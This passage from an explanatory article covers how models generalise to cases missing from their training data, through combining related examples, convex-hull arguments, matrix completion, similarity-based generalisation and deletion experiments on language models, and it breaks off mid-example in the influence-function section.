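# Can a model handle situations missing from its training data by combining related examples?

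## What does it mean for a situation to be absent from the training data?

Generalisation is a model's ability to give correct answers for cases that were not in its training data. Most of a model's usefulness depends on this ability, since a sentence, a photograph or a day's weather rarely repeats exactly. One way to generalise is to combine several related examples that each supply part of the answer. How well this works depends on what is missing from the training data.

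### Training and testing

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program gives the model an example, compares its output with the recorded answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for millions or billions of examples. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the answer is the next word or word fragment. A model's training distribution is the range of cases it learned from and how often each occurred.

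Large models usually begin with pretraining, a long stage of training on broad data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the model's weights again. In-context learning does not change the weights. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model's output draws on them.

A big enough network can reproduce the answer to every training example, like a lookup table, so its score on those examples is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones. Developers therefore hold some examples back for testing. According to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), the usual method for decades was to split a collection at random into a training part and a test part. Scores on such tests rose quickly. On GLUE, a popular suite of language tasks, they went from between 60 and 70 at its release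 in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. But models with top scores on random splits failed when the test text came from a different genre, had longer sentences or recombined familiar parts. A randomly chosen test item comes from the same distribution as the training items, so it may be new only in the sense that the exact item wasn't in the training part.

### Five kinds of absence

A situation can be absent from the training data in several ways. Suppose a model is trained on one café's records of customers' questions, staff's answers, prices and daily sales. A customer asks what a little coffee would set her back. Many records contain the same question, but none in those words, so only the wording is new. Another customer asks the price of a large tea. The records include large coffees and small teas but no large tea, so the combination is new. The owner wants a sales forecast for a day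 of 40 degrees, but the hottest day on record reached 31, so the value is outside the range in the data. Then the café switches from charging by the cup to charging by the hour. The pricing rule is new, and the hourly rate can't be worked out from the old prices. Finally, somebody asks for the birthday of the man at the corner table. This is an arbitrary fact, one that no rule links to other facts, and nothing in the records states it or bears on it.

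Triangulation means inferring an unseen case from several related seen cases, each of which determines part of the answer. For example, if a small coffee costs 2.00, a large coffee 3.00 and a small tea 1.50, then size adds 1.00 and a large tea should cost 2.50, even though no single record gives that price. The inference treats each case as a combination of separate features, or factors (here, drink and size), and assumes that size adds the same amount whatever the drink. If the café charges extra for the pot that a large tea needs, the two factors interact and the estimate is too low.

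New wording is easier to handle, because other phrasings of the question lead to the same answer. When a value lies outside the range in the training data, combining related examples helps only if the trend continues. Sales may rise with temperature up to 31 degrees but collapse at 40, when people stay at home. A model can't work out a new rule unless the rule's parts appear elsewhere, such as in the records of a car park that charges by the hour, or someone gives examples of the rule in the prompt. It can't work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays, however many it has seen.

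Even when the training data contains all the parts a situation requires, a model may fail to combine them. In *Assessing Combinational Generalization of Language Models in Biased Scenarios*, Fang, Fu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to judge whether a verdict, such as "It is great" or "It is terrible", matched the Yelp customer review it was added to. The training set paired positive reviews with the positive verdict and negative reviews with the negative one as matches, and neutral reviews with either verdict as mismatches. It included positive reviews and the verdict "It is terrible", but never paired them. On such unseen combinations, the largest model, RoBERTa-Large, was right 83 to 84% of the time. With the verdict "It is okay", which never appeared in the fine-tuning data, its accuracy fell to between 12 and 33%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. On a harder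 task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same model reached only 38 to 46% on unseen combinations of parts that had all occurred in training.

### Interpolation and the convex hull

A common claim is that models only interpolate. With a single feature, interpolation is prediction between observed values and extrapolation is prediction beyond them. For example, 25 degrees lies inside the range of the café's records, and 40 lies outside it. With many features, researchers often replace "between" with "inside the convex hull", the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull's outline is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins placed at the points. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes using the hull to classify predictions for test points inside it as interpolation and those outside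 it as extrapolation, but warns that this method becomes useless once the features outnumber the examples.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, pressed this much further. A new point lies outside the hull whenever there is some direction, some weighted sum of the features, along which it goes further than every training point. With one feature there are just two ways to be extreme, larger than the largest or smaller than the smallest. With hundreds of features there are so many that nearly every new point is extreme in one of them. They cite a theorem for *N* training points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point from the same ball falls inside the hull goes to 1 if

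$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and to 0 if *N* is smaller than that. For 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion examples, and even a small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has nearly 800 pixels.

Real images behaved the same way. Balestriero and his co-authors took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network turns each photograph into 512 numbers. When they used only 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test photographs lay inside the hull of the training photographs. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Since such networks classify new photographs well, they concluded that whether a photograph lies inside the hull does not predict whether the network will classify it correctly.

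Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometry but disputed the choice of space. He trained small image classifiers and compressed the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer using a second network with a narrow middle. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy, and in that compressed space most test images lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that methods for reducing dimensions can make points look interior when they are not, so this result calls for some caution, although the preserved accuracy supports it. Like Balestriero and colleagues, Bonnasse-Gahot found that membership of the hull was a poor guide to accuracy. He found that closeness to individual training examples was a better guide.

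The large tea shows how odd the hull criterion is. If the two drinks are coded as 0 and 1, and the two sizes likewise, the four items on the menu are the corners of a square. The three known corners form a triangle, and the fourth lies outside it. Pricing a large tea therefore counts as extrapolation under the hull criterion, even though both the drink and the size are familiar.

So the claim that models only interpolate is either false or much weaker than it sounds. It is false for raw data and for the full set of a network's internal numbers, since almost every successful answer there concerns a point outside the hull of the training examples. It may well be true of small image classifiers in a compressed space, but a point "between" the training examples there can still be a case that nobody recorded. The strong version still appears in *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), which starts from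 the premise that a language model is a statistical interpolator and places one boundary of what it can produce at the convex hull of the training distribution. That hull covers everything the source of the data could have yielded, not just the examples it did yield, so the theorem does not refute the definition outright. But only the actual examples shaped the weights, and models already work outside the hull of those examples. The older sense of extrapolation, predicting beyond the range of values seen in training, is still useful for a single factor, as with the day of 40 degrees.

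### Why data alone do not settle an unseen case

A large tea could cost 9.00 without contradicting the café's records. The figure of 2.50 comes from the records and an assumption about how prices relate. In machine learning, a learner's inductive bias is its built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, worked with inputs of seven binary digits, which makes 128 possible cases, each with a yes-or-no answer. If a learner sees 64 of them, 2^64 rules (about 2 × 10^19) agree with everything it has seen and differ only on the rest. A learner that picks among these rules at random does no better than chance on the unseen half, because for every rule that gives "yes" for an unseen case, another gives "no" and matches it everywhere else. The "no free lunch" theorems extend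 this to all learners. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner averages exactly 50% on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems. They trace the problem of generalizing to unseen cases to David Hume, who asked in 1748 what justifies the belief that past patterns will continue.

Learning works in practice because the problems people care about are not a random draw from all possible problems. Goldblum and colleagues show that real datasets compress well, that is, a short computer program can reproduce their regularities, and that neural networks are also biased towards short descriptions, some even before training. Mingard and colleagues tested how much this bias matters by weakening it. When the true rule was simple, networks with a weaker bias fitted the same 64 cases perfectly but did markedly worse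 on the other 64. When the true rule was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. A bias towards simplicity therefore helps only when the problem is simple in the way the bias favours.

A model can also pick the wrong rule. The training set that Fang and colleagues built allows a model to ignore the verdict and answer "mismatch" for neutral reviews and "match" for all others. That rule fits every training pair but gets every unseen combination wrong, which would explain the scores below 50%. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) measures this kind of ambiguity by how much any two models of a given class can disagree at a given distance outside the training range if they behave identically within it. The disagreement is zero at distance zero and grows with distance. Choosing a narrower class, which amounts to making a stronger assumption, limits the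 disagreement, but adding more data of the same kind may not.

### Making sure that a case is absent

To show triangulation, an experimenter has to rule out direct evidence, meaning training examples that contain the phenomenon being tested. Indirect evidence, meaning examples that lack the phenomenon but share informative structure with it, should stay in the training data. The four usual experimental designs all let some direct evidence through.

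The most thorough way to ensure that a phenomenon is absent from the training data is to delete it from the corpus and train a model from scratch. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) did this with an unusual English construction, "a beautiful five days", in a corpus of 100 million words. The search pattern found 2,448 instances, about 0.02% of all utterances. In a final hand-checked sample, it caught 17 of 18 instances, and the one it missed looked like a typing error. Because some instances might have remained, Misra and Mahowald also planted 300 scrambled versions of the phrase in the corpus to see whether so few examples would teach the model the scrambled order, and their conclusions held. Few people can repeat this with the largest models, since retraining costs too much and the training text is often secret.

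A small share of unintended text matters more as a corpus grows. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, examined corpora treated as English-only. Less than 1% of the text was in other languages, but that still amounted to hundreds of millions of tokens (words or word fragments), and the model did better in languages that had more text in the corpus. An ability that looked like transfer from English therefore had direct training examples behind it. A careful audit can at least set an upper limit on such leakage. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) sampled 5,000 lines from each of its single-language corpora and found English in 1.54% of the Swahili lines, 0.08% of the French lines and none of the Russian lines.

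Near-duplicates are harder to catch than verbatim copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. These are minimum figures, since the search covered all the later training data but only 1% of the pretraining text. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. A test item with such a duplicate is new only in its wording. When the team fine-tuned models on reworded copies of half of a reasoning test, at a rate they estimated from the real corpus, accuracy on the other half also rose by 10 to 11 percentage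 points.

Holding out combinations takes less work than deletion. The test designer includes every part in the training data but reserves certain pairings for the test. In *COGS* (2020), which tests turning sentences into formal meanings, the reserved pairings of words and grammatical roles never occur in training. But this guarantees their absence only from the data the experimenter controls, and a pretrained model has already been trained on other data. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) replaced the words in such tests with items absent from pretraining. The scores of pretrained models dropped sharply while models without pretraining scored as before, which showed that earlier exposure had inflated the original results.

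*Exploring Continual Learning of Compositional Generalization in NLI* (2024) replaced words with invented ones, such as "blicke" for "manage" and "ozf" for "dog", to rule out earlier exposure, and its findings held. But invented words only guarantee that the wording is new. Each verb kept its logical behaviour, so the model may still have been using a familiar rule. A low score is also ambiguous, because strange strings of letters may cause errors that have nothing to do with combining examples. Invented material stops being new once it is published and enters a later training corpus.

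Events later than the data look safest, since nobody can record what has not happened. In practice experimenters seldom wait for the future. They take a model with a stated cutoff date and ask about events between that date and the present. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, list the ways in which this goes wrong:

- Cutoff dates are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the correct date of a presidential meeting in mid-November once a prompt told it that its cutoff was November. (It may have guessed, as Paleka and his co-authors concede, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October.)
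- The choice of question can give away the answer. Anyone who scores in 2025 a question on whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100 must already know that she did not, since she would have reached that age only in 2026.
- Search engines return misdated pages, and they rank old pages by what became important later. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 brought up the city's virology institute.

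*OracleProto* (2026) adds that the effective cutoff can differ from topic to topic within one model. Telling a model to disregard later facts doesn't help either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that a model may leave those facts out of its written reasoning while its forecasts still benefit from them. Even a clean cutoff establishes only whether an event came after the training data, not how much it differs from earlier events. Next month's interest-rate decision, unlike next month's lottery numbers, may follow the pattern of twenty earlier ones.

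## How can related examples determine a case that nobody has recorded?

The price of the large tea came from three recorded prices and the assumption that size adds the same amount to every drink. A table with abstract labels shows how much of the answer comes from the records and how much from the assumption.

### A table with one empty cell

Let one factor take the values A and B and the other the values X and Y, and write f(A,X) for the answer that belongs to A together with X. The records give three answers out of four:

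| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 5 |
| **B** | 7 | ? |

Suppose first that the factors add. Moving from X to Y raises the answer by 2 in row A, so it must also raise it by 2 in row B:

$$f(B,Y) = f(B,X) + f(A,Y) - f(A,X) = 7 + 5 - 3 = 9$$

If the factors multiply, moving from X to Y multiplies the answer by 5/3 in both rows, and the fourth cell is 7 × 5/3, or about 11.7. If the factors can interact in any way, the fourth cell can be any number.

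All three assumptions fit the records perfectly. An additive table of this size has three adjustable numbers (a starting value, a step between rows and a step between columns), so it can match any values in the three recorded cells. Recording the same cells a thousand more times would not help a learner choose between 9 and 11.7. The choice has to depend on something else, such as knowledge of how prices work, other tables of the same kind, or the learner's inductive bias.

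The interaction is the amount by which the additive prediction misses:

$$I = f(B,Y) - f(B,X) - f(A,Y) + f(A,X)$$

In the multiplying table, *I* is about 2.7. It becomes zero if we replace the numbers with their logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so some interactions depend only on the scale of measurement. Others, such as those in customs that reverse between neighbouring cultures, remain under any rescaling that keeps the order of the answers. Suppose a gesture is polite at weddings and rude at funerals in country A, and the reverse is true in country B. If polite is 1 and rude is 0, the three known cells are 1, 0 and 0. The additive prediction for a funeral in B is then −1, but the correct value is 1.

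### How few cells fix a larger table

In an additive table with *n* rows and *m* columns, every answer is a row number plus a column number:

$$f(i,j) = r_i + c_j$$

That makes *n* + *m* numbers, but one of them is redundant, since adding 10 to every row number and subtracting 10 from every column number leaves the table unchanged. So *n* + *m* − 1 well-placed cells are enough. That is five of the nine cells in a 3 by 3 table, and 199 of the 10,000 cells in a 100 by 100 table.

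To see what "well-placed" means, draw a dot for every row and every column, and for each recorded cell draw a line between its row and its column. The recorded cells determine the whole table exactly when the lines join all the dots into one connected network. Take a table of 3 by 3 in which the records hold the cells (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3) and (3,3), with the row given first. They form a chain from column 1 to row 3, and following the chain with alternating signs gives the unseen cell at its ends:

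$$f(3,1) = f(3,3) - f(2,3) + f(2,2) - f(1,2) + f(1,1)$$

Each intermediate row or column number is added once and subtracted once, so only the third row number plus the first column number remains.

A different set of five cells may not determine the rest of the table. If the records hold the four cells where rows 1 and 2 meet columns 1 and 2, and also (3,3), then row 3 and column 3 are linked only to each other. Adding 100 to the third row number and subtracting 100 from the third column number would leave every recorded cell unchanged but raise the prediction for (3,1) by 100. If a row has no recorded cells, any row number fits it, so the café's records cannot determine the price of a drink it has never sold, however many other drinks they contain.

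Real records also contain errors, which accumulate over long chains. If each recorded number is typically off by 1, independently of the rest, an estimate from three cells is typically off by about 1.7 and one from five cells by about 2.2. Cells beyond the minimum provide shorter routes to the unseen cell. They also make it possible to test the assumption that the factors simply add, because the assumption is wrong if two routes disagree by more than the errors allow. With exactly *n* + *m* − 1 linked cells, there is only one route to each answer, so the assumption can't be tested.

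When the effects of the factors add, the share of cases that must be recorded shrinks as the number of factors grows. Three factors with ten values each make 1,000 possible cases, but 1 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 28 recorded cases are enough to determine them all. These are one baseline case and, for each factor, the nine cases that differ from the baseline only in that factor. If every pair of factors may also interact, each of the three pairs requires 9 × 9 = 81 more cases, for a total of 271. If all three factors may interact freely, all 1,000 cases must be recorded, because none can be worked out from the others.

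### Matrix completion and repeated interactions

Between simple addition and complete freedom lie tables in which factors interact, but in only a few ways that recur throughout the table. Mathematicians call such tables low-rank. Each row *i* has a short list of hidden scores *a*, each column *j* has a list *b* of the same length, and the answer is the sum of their products:

$$f(i,j) = a_{i1}b_{j1} + a_{i2}b_{j2} + \dots + a_{ir}b_{jr}$$

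The rank of a table is the smallest number of products, *r*, that must be added together to reproduce each cell. For viewers and films, one product might multiply how much a viewer likes comedy by how comic the film is. The multiplying table above has rank 1, and an additive table has a rank of at most 2. Filling in the missing cells of a low-rank table is called matrix completion. A rank-*r* table with *n* rows and *m* columns has *r*(*n* + *m* − *r*) free numbers, so a rank-5 table of 1,000 viewers and 1,000 films has 9,975, about 1% of its million cells.

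In a low-rank table every row is a mixture of a few basic rows, which is how completion finds a missing answer:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Viewer P** | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| **Viewer Q** | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| **Viewer R** | 5 | 5 | ? |

Viewer Q rates the first film six points higher than P does and the second film two points lower, so viewer and film interact and the additive method fails. But R rates both films 5, halfway between P's and Q's ratings. No other mixture of their rows gives those two ratings, so if the table has rank 2, R's rating of the third film must also be halfway between theirs, which is 7. The interaction doesn't prevent this prediction because the recorded ratings already show it.

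Much of the older theory of matrix completion assumes that cells are missing at random, so that the gaps are scattered over the table. A training set more often lacks a whole region, such as every picture of a certain group of objects against a certain group of backgrounds. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, treated this situation as matrix completion. They split the rows into two groups and the columns into two groups, which cuts the table into four blocks. The training data cover three blocks, and the test falls on the fourth. In the simplest case, where the first block (the core) has an inverse and the same rank as the whole table, the fourth block follows from the other three:

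$$M_{22} = M_{21}\,M_{11}^{-1}\,M_{12}$$

With one number in each block this is 7 × 1/3 × 5, the multiplying answer from the first table.

Their central condition is that every feature that affects the unseen block must also affect the core. If Q's ratings were instead 4, 12 and 10, and R's first two were 3 and 9, R's row could be one and a half times P's, which gives 6 for the third film, or three quarters of Q's, which gives 7.5. The records support several answers because whatever sets the third film apart doesn't show in the ratings of the first two. An interaction that occurs only in the unseen block causes the same problem. For example, if two drugs are harmless alone but dangerous together, records of patients who took at most one of them don't show the danger.

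Real tables rarely have exactly low rank. They usually have a few strong patterns and many progressively weaker ones. Earlier guarantees for tables with a missing region required either an exact rank or a sharp drop from the strong patterns to the weak. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the error on the unseen block can shrink to zero even when the patterns weaken gradually, but their proof relies on a special two-stage training procedure. For ordinary one-stage training, their guarantee requires that the patterns weaken fast enough and that the learned scores satisfy a further condition, which they did not know how to ensure in general.

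### Turning an out-of-range value into an unseen combination

Matrix completion needs rows and columns that occur in the data, so it can't be applied directly to a value beyond the recorded range, which has no row. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) solves this for some problems by treating the new value as an unseen combination of two factors that do occur in the data, a known case (the anchor) and a difference from it. Suppose that a model has learned from inputs between 20 and 40 and has to predict the output for 45. It can take 35 as the anchor and add a difference of 10. The training data contain the input 35 and also contain differences of 10, such as the one between 20 and 30, but they don't contain that difference added to 35.

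During training, the model predicts each example from another example and the difference between them. It turns the difference Δ into one list of numbers and the anchor *x*′ into a second list of equal length, then multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up:

$$h(x) = f(\Delta) \cdot g(x'), \qquad \Delta = x - x'$$

This is the low-rank formula again, with differences as rows and anchors as columns. Some functions, such as a sine wave, fit it exactly, because sin(*x*′ + Δ) equals sin *x*′ cos Δ + cos *x*′ sin Δ, a sum of two products.

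Netanyahu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and on finding where to grasp an object. In a pushing task, the demonstrations all had goals on one side of a table, and the test goals were on the other. An ordinary neural network missed the goal by an average of 0.258 in the simulator's units, compared with 0.020 for the method and 0.012 for the expert demonstrator. In another task, a slider had to strike a ball so that it rolled to a target. The training balls had masses from 60 to 130 and the test balls from 5 to 15, and the method reduced the average error from 0.469 to 0.149. When the task was to reach a goal without pushing an object, a plain linear model did as well as the method.

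With training inputs between 20 and 40, the method can reach only from 0 to 60, because it adds a familiar difference to an anchor and those differences are at most 20. In the experiments, predictions were accurate up to one width of the training range on either side, but no further. The method also needs cases to be described in a form where subtraction is meaningful. Subtracting two temperatures makes sense, but subtracting one photograph from another, pixel by pixel, mostly does not. *Learning to Extrapolate* reports good predictions for periodic functions and much worse ones for polynomials, and attributes this to the repetition in periodic functions, which gives them a low rank. That can't be the whole explanation, because polynomials can also be written as a sum of a few products. The square (*x*′ + Δ)² = *x*′² + 2*x*′Δ + Δ², for example, needs only three. Training may not arrive at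 a short formula even when one exists.

*Compositional Conservatism* (2024) applied the same conversion to offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from a fixed log of past actions and cannot try new ones. The conversion again works only under assumptions about the problem. A 40-degree day at the café could break those assumptions. The records may include a 25-degree day and a 15-degree difference between days, but neither reflects customers who stay home in the heat.

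### Generalising by similarity

A learner can also do without factors and borrow the answer from whichever recorded cases most resemble the new one. Psychologists have studied this kind of generalisation in people and animals for decades. In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed a universal law for it. The readiness to extend a property from one thing to another falls exponentially with the distance *d* between them:

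$$g(d) = e^{-kd}$$

If one step of distance halves the readiness, two steps leave a quarter of it and three leave an eighth. To measure this psychological distance, researchers collect people's judgments of similarity or records of which items they confuse. A program then places the items on a map so that items people treat as alike lie close together.

*Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) explains where the exponential curve comes from. A bird that has eaten one good worm can assume that this worm lies in some region of the map occupied by good worms, but it doesn't know the region's size or position. Along one dimension, a region of width *s* that contains the first worm also contains a second worm at distance *d* with probability 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is larger than *s*. Averaging this probability over all possible widths gives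 the curve. If widths follow the density *k*²*s*e^(−*ks*), the average is exactly e^(−*kd*), and many other assumptions about width lead to nearly the same shape.

Most early evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli such as colours and Morse signals. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each, using 605,019 human judgments. Some participants rated how similar two pictures were. Others answered questions such as how likely one animal was to have an invented enzyme if another animal had it. The team concluded that the law holds for these pictures too. Their program built each map from the same judgments it was meant to explain, so a falling curve was expected and only its shape tested the law. Judgments about enzymes correlated fairly strongly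 with similarity for animals (0.71) but weakly for vegetables (0.36), so something besides overall resemblance guided people's inferences.

Similarity gives a different answer from either rule for the first table. The empty cell (B,Y) shares one factor value with the 5, one with the 7, and none with the 3. If each differing factor counts as one unit of distance and *k* is 1, the weighted average of the three known answers is about 5.5. No choice of *k* can raise it above 7, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The additive rule gives 9 because it adds the difference between two known answers to the third. In many everyday cases the two methods agree, so a correct prediction doesn't show which one a model used. An experiment meant to show triangulation needs cases like this one, where averaging the nearest examples gives the wrong answer.

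People use more than the nearest example when they judge a new case. In *Category-based induction*, Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990) studied arguments such as "Grizzly bears love onions. Therefore, all bears love onions." They proposed that two factors make such an argument convincing. The first is how similar the premises are to the conclusion. In an example from *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, people who are told that dogs have sesamoid bones are more willing to believe that wolves have them than that cows do. The second is how well the premises, taken together, resemble the members of the smallest category that includes both premises and conclusion. Lions and mice are therefore better premises than lions and tigers for a conclusion about all mammals. Nearly every mammal that resembles a tiger also resembles a lion, so adding tigers helps little, while mice resemble small mammals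 that lions don't. Psychologists call this preference for varied premises the diversity principle.

The principle has exceptions. In a review, Heit (2000) counted it among the basic findings on inductive reasoning, but described the evidence for children as mixed and noted that too much diversity may not help even adults. Other knowledge can also override the principle. Polar bears and penguins are very different animals, but a trait they share may come from living in the cold, so it is weak evidence that camels have it.

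Under the similarity account, varied examples help because they give every new case a fairly close neighbour. In an additive table, they can also help when a new case has no close neighbour, as long as the records link its row to its column. Ten records from a single row show how ten columns differ, but nothing about any other row. If the ten records are instead spread over several rows and columns, they can link them all, which is enough to calculate the unrecorded cells.

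### How a network could carry this structure

A neural network contains no table, but it turns every input into a list of internal numbers, a vector, from which its last layers compute the answer. Suppose that the vector for a red triangle is a vector for "red" plus a vector for "triangle", and likewise for every other colour and shape. Then the rule from the first table holds for each internal number separately:

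$$v(\text{red triangle}) = v(\text{red square}) + v(\text{blue triangle}) - v(\text{blue square})$$

A red triangle that never occurred in training would still get a vector in the right place, and the later layers could process it like any other vector. This can work even when the answers don't add. For example, if the internal numbers behave like logarithms, the network can add them, and a final step can turn the sum into a product.

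Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, worked out how much data such a network would need. They proved that, for two factors with *n* values each, two combinations per value are enough to classify all unseen combinations perfectly if the vectors are additive and otherwise independent of one another. That is 2*n* cells, one more than the minimum of 2*n* − 1 for an additive table. The cells must also be linked. If four colours and four shapes are split into two separate 2-by-2 blocks, each value still has two combinations, but no cell connects the two blocks.

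Training does not guarantee vectors of this kind. Uselis and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch on two factors with three values each, showing them six of the nine combinations. In an additive table of that size, five linked cells are enough to determine the rest. The classifiers were almost perfect on the six combinations they had seen, but on the other three their accuracy at recognising coloured digits fell by around 78%. The test was lenient, because the team picked the version of each network that scored best on the unseen combinations. A later section covers how many combinations a network needs in practice.

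As with the Yelp reviews, a network can learn a rule that fits every combination it has seen and fails on the rest. For example, if no red digit in the training set is a 7, ruling out 7 for every red picture causes no errors in training. The network's internal vectors may also contain all the information but arrange it badly. A simple classifier can often read both colour and shape from these vectors when it is trained on every combination, but if it is trained only on the seen combinations, its boundary may leave the unseen one on the wrong side.

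Restricting how a network combines its inputs can greatly reduce its error. In the pushing task, Netanyahu and colleagues also gave anchors and differences to an ordinary network that could combine them in any way. Its average error was 0.159, compared with 0.020 for the version that had to multiply two separate lists. Both networks received the same inputs, so most of the improvement came from the restriction.

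Large pretrained image models, which have no such restriction, seem to learn the additive structure in part. Uselis and colleagues tested several, including CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. They estimated a vector for each factor value from two combinations per value, then used these vectors to classify the remaining combinations. In every collection of pictures, the best model was right more than 90% of the time on at least one factor, but no model reached the perfect score that fully additive vectors would give. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes. The high scores may be partly due to direct evidence in the pretraining pictures.

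## Can a language model learn a pattern that was deleted from its training text?

Several teams have deleted grammatical patterns from a corpus, trained small language models on the remaining text and tested them on what was missing.

### Deleting "a beautiful five days"

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days" even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald trained some transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on a 100-million-word corpus that included this construction, and others on a copy with it removed. The models were small, with 97 million weights, and each result is an average over three training runs with different random starts.

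The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. Each phrase came with four corrupted versions. For "a whopping ninety pages" these would be "a ninety whopping pages", "whopping ninety pages", "a ninety pages" and "a whopping pages". The model got an item right only if it scored the correct phrase above all four. The score was

$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\,\log\frac{p_m(C \mid \text{preceding words})}{p_u(C)}$$

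where *p_m* is the probability that the model gives to the phrase *C*, *p_u* is the probability based only on how common its words are, and |*C*| is its length. Dividing by *p_u* keeps a phrase from scoring well just because it consists of common words. This matters because deleting sentences changes how common each word is.

Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, the probability of winning four independent coin tosses. But all four comparisons involve the same correct phrase, so they are not independent. A model that scored the five phrases at random would rank the correct one highest one time in five, so 20% is a fairer baseline.

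The models got about 70% right when the construction was in the corpus and 47% when it wasn't, which is still far above either baseline. Two larger models trained on ordinary text, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, got 78% and 83%. Simple models that predict each word from the one or three words before it got 0%, so short word sequences alone can't explain the result.

The models trained without the construction also matched people on some of its finer restrictions. People accept "mere" or "hefty" in the adjective slot but reject "a blue five pencils", because "blue" describes each pencil rather than the group of five. The models' scores showed the same pattern, with or without the construction in training.

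Misra and Mahowald also tested whether a model could learn any word order equally well. They replaced the deleted phrases with the same words in an order that English never uses, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this corpus scored only 37% on the scrambled order, although the corpus contained thousands of examples of it. They scored about 43% on the real order, which they had never seen. Something in the rest of the corpus must have helped them learn the real order.

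### Which related phrases helped?

Misra and Mahowald considered several patterns that the model might combine. "A few days" shows that "a" can come before a plural noun. "Five miles is a long way to go" shows that a plural amount can count as a single thing. Adjectives often follow "a" directly, as in "a beautiful day", and in the corpus they do so about 14.6 times as often as numerals. Each pattern determines part of the new phrase, so if the model combines them, it is triangulating.

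To find out, they deleted each pattern in turn along with the construction itself, replacing the deleted text with other text from the corpus to keep the amount of training constant. Deleting "a few days" and similar phrases made the unseen phrases much less likely, as did deleting those phrases together with plural amounts that take singular verbs. Making adjectives and numerals equally frequent after "a" also had a large effect. Deleting phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, even though they look most like the target. Removing a large amount of unrelated text did much less damage than removing the patterns that mattered.

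According to the paper's summary, deleting related phrases in this experiment, such as those that treat a plural amount as singular, lowered the likelihood the models gave to unseen examples of the construction by an average of 36.5%. This figure measures likelihood, not accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the drop from 70% to 47%.

The related phrases mattered much less when the construction itself was in the corpus, but the variety of its examples still made a difference. Misra and Mahowald split the 2,448 examples into two halves. One was repetitive, with many phrases like "a great many things", while the other had more varied words, as in "a massive 108 years". Models trained on the varied half gave higher scores to new examples, in line with the diversity principle in human reasoning. Varying only the numerals had little effect.

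### Finding the indirect evidence with influence functions

This method can only test patterns that a researcher has thought of. Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training*, deleted the direct evidence for 15 grammatical patterns, one at a time, from a corpus of Wikipedia text, and accuracy generally fell only modestly. They did not identify the sentences that made up for the loss. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for those sentences by estimating how much each sentence in the corpus contributed to learning each of the same 15 patterns.

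The direct way to measure a sentence's contribution is to delete it, retrain the model and see what changes. With 2.4 million sentences, that would take 2.4 million training runs. An influence function estimates the change from a single trained model:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

The left side is the change in a test error *f* when training leaves out sentence *i*. On the right, *N* is the number of training sentences. The list *g_i* gives, for each weight, how fast the error on sentence *i* changes as that weight changes. The list *q* does the same for the test error. If the two lists point in similar directions, a change that improves the model on the sentence also improves it on the test, so leaving the sentence out should make the test error rise. The matrix *H* describes how steeply the overall training error rises when the weights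 move, and its inverse gives less importance to the weights that raise this error most when moved.

Suppose a model has two weights and 1,000 training sentences, with *g* = (2, 1) and *q* = (1, 3). If *H* has the values 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the estimate is

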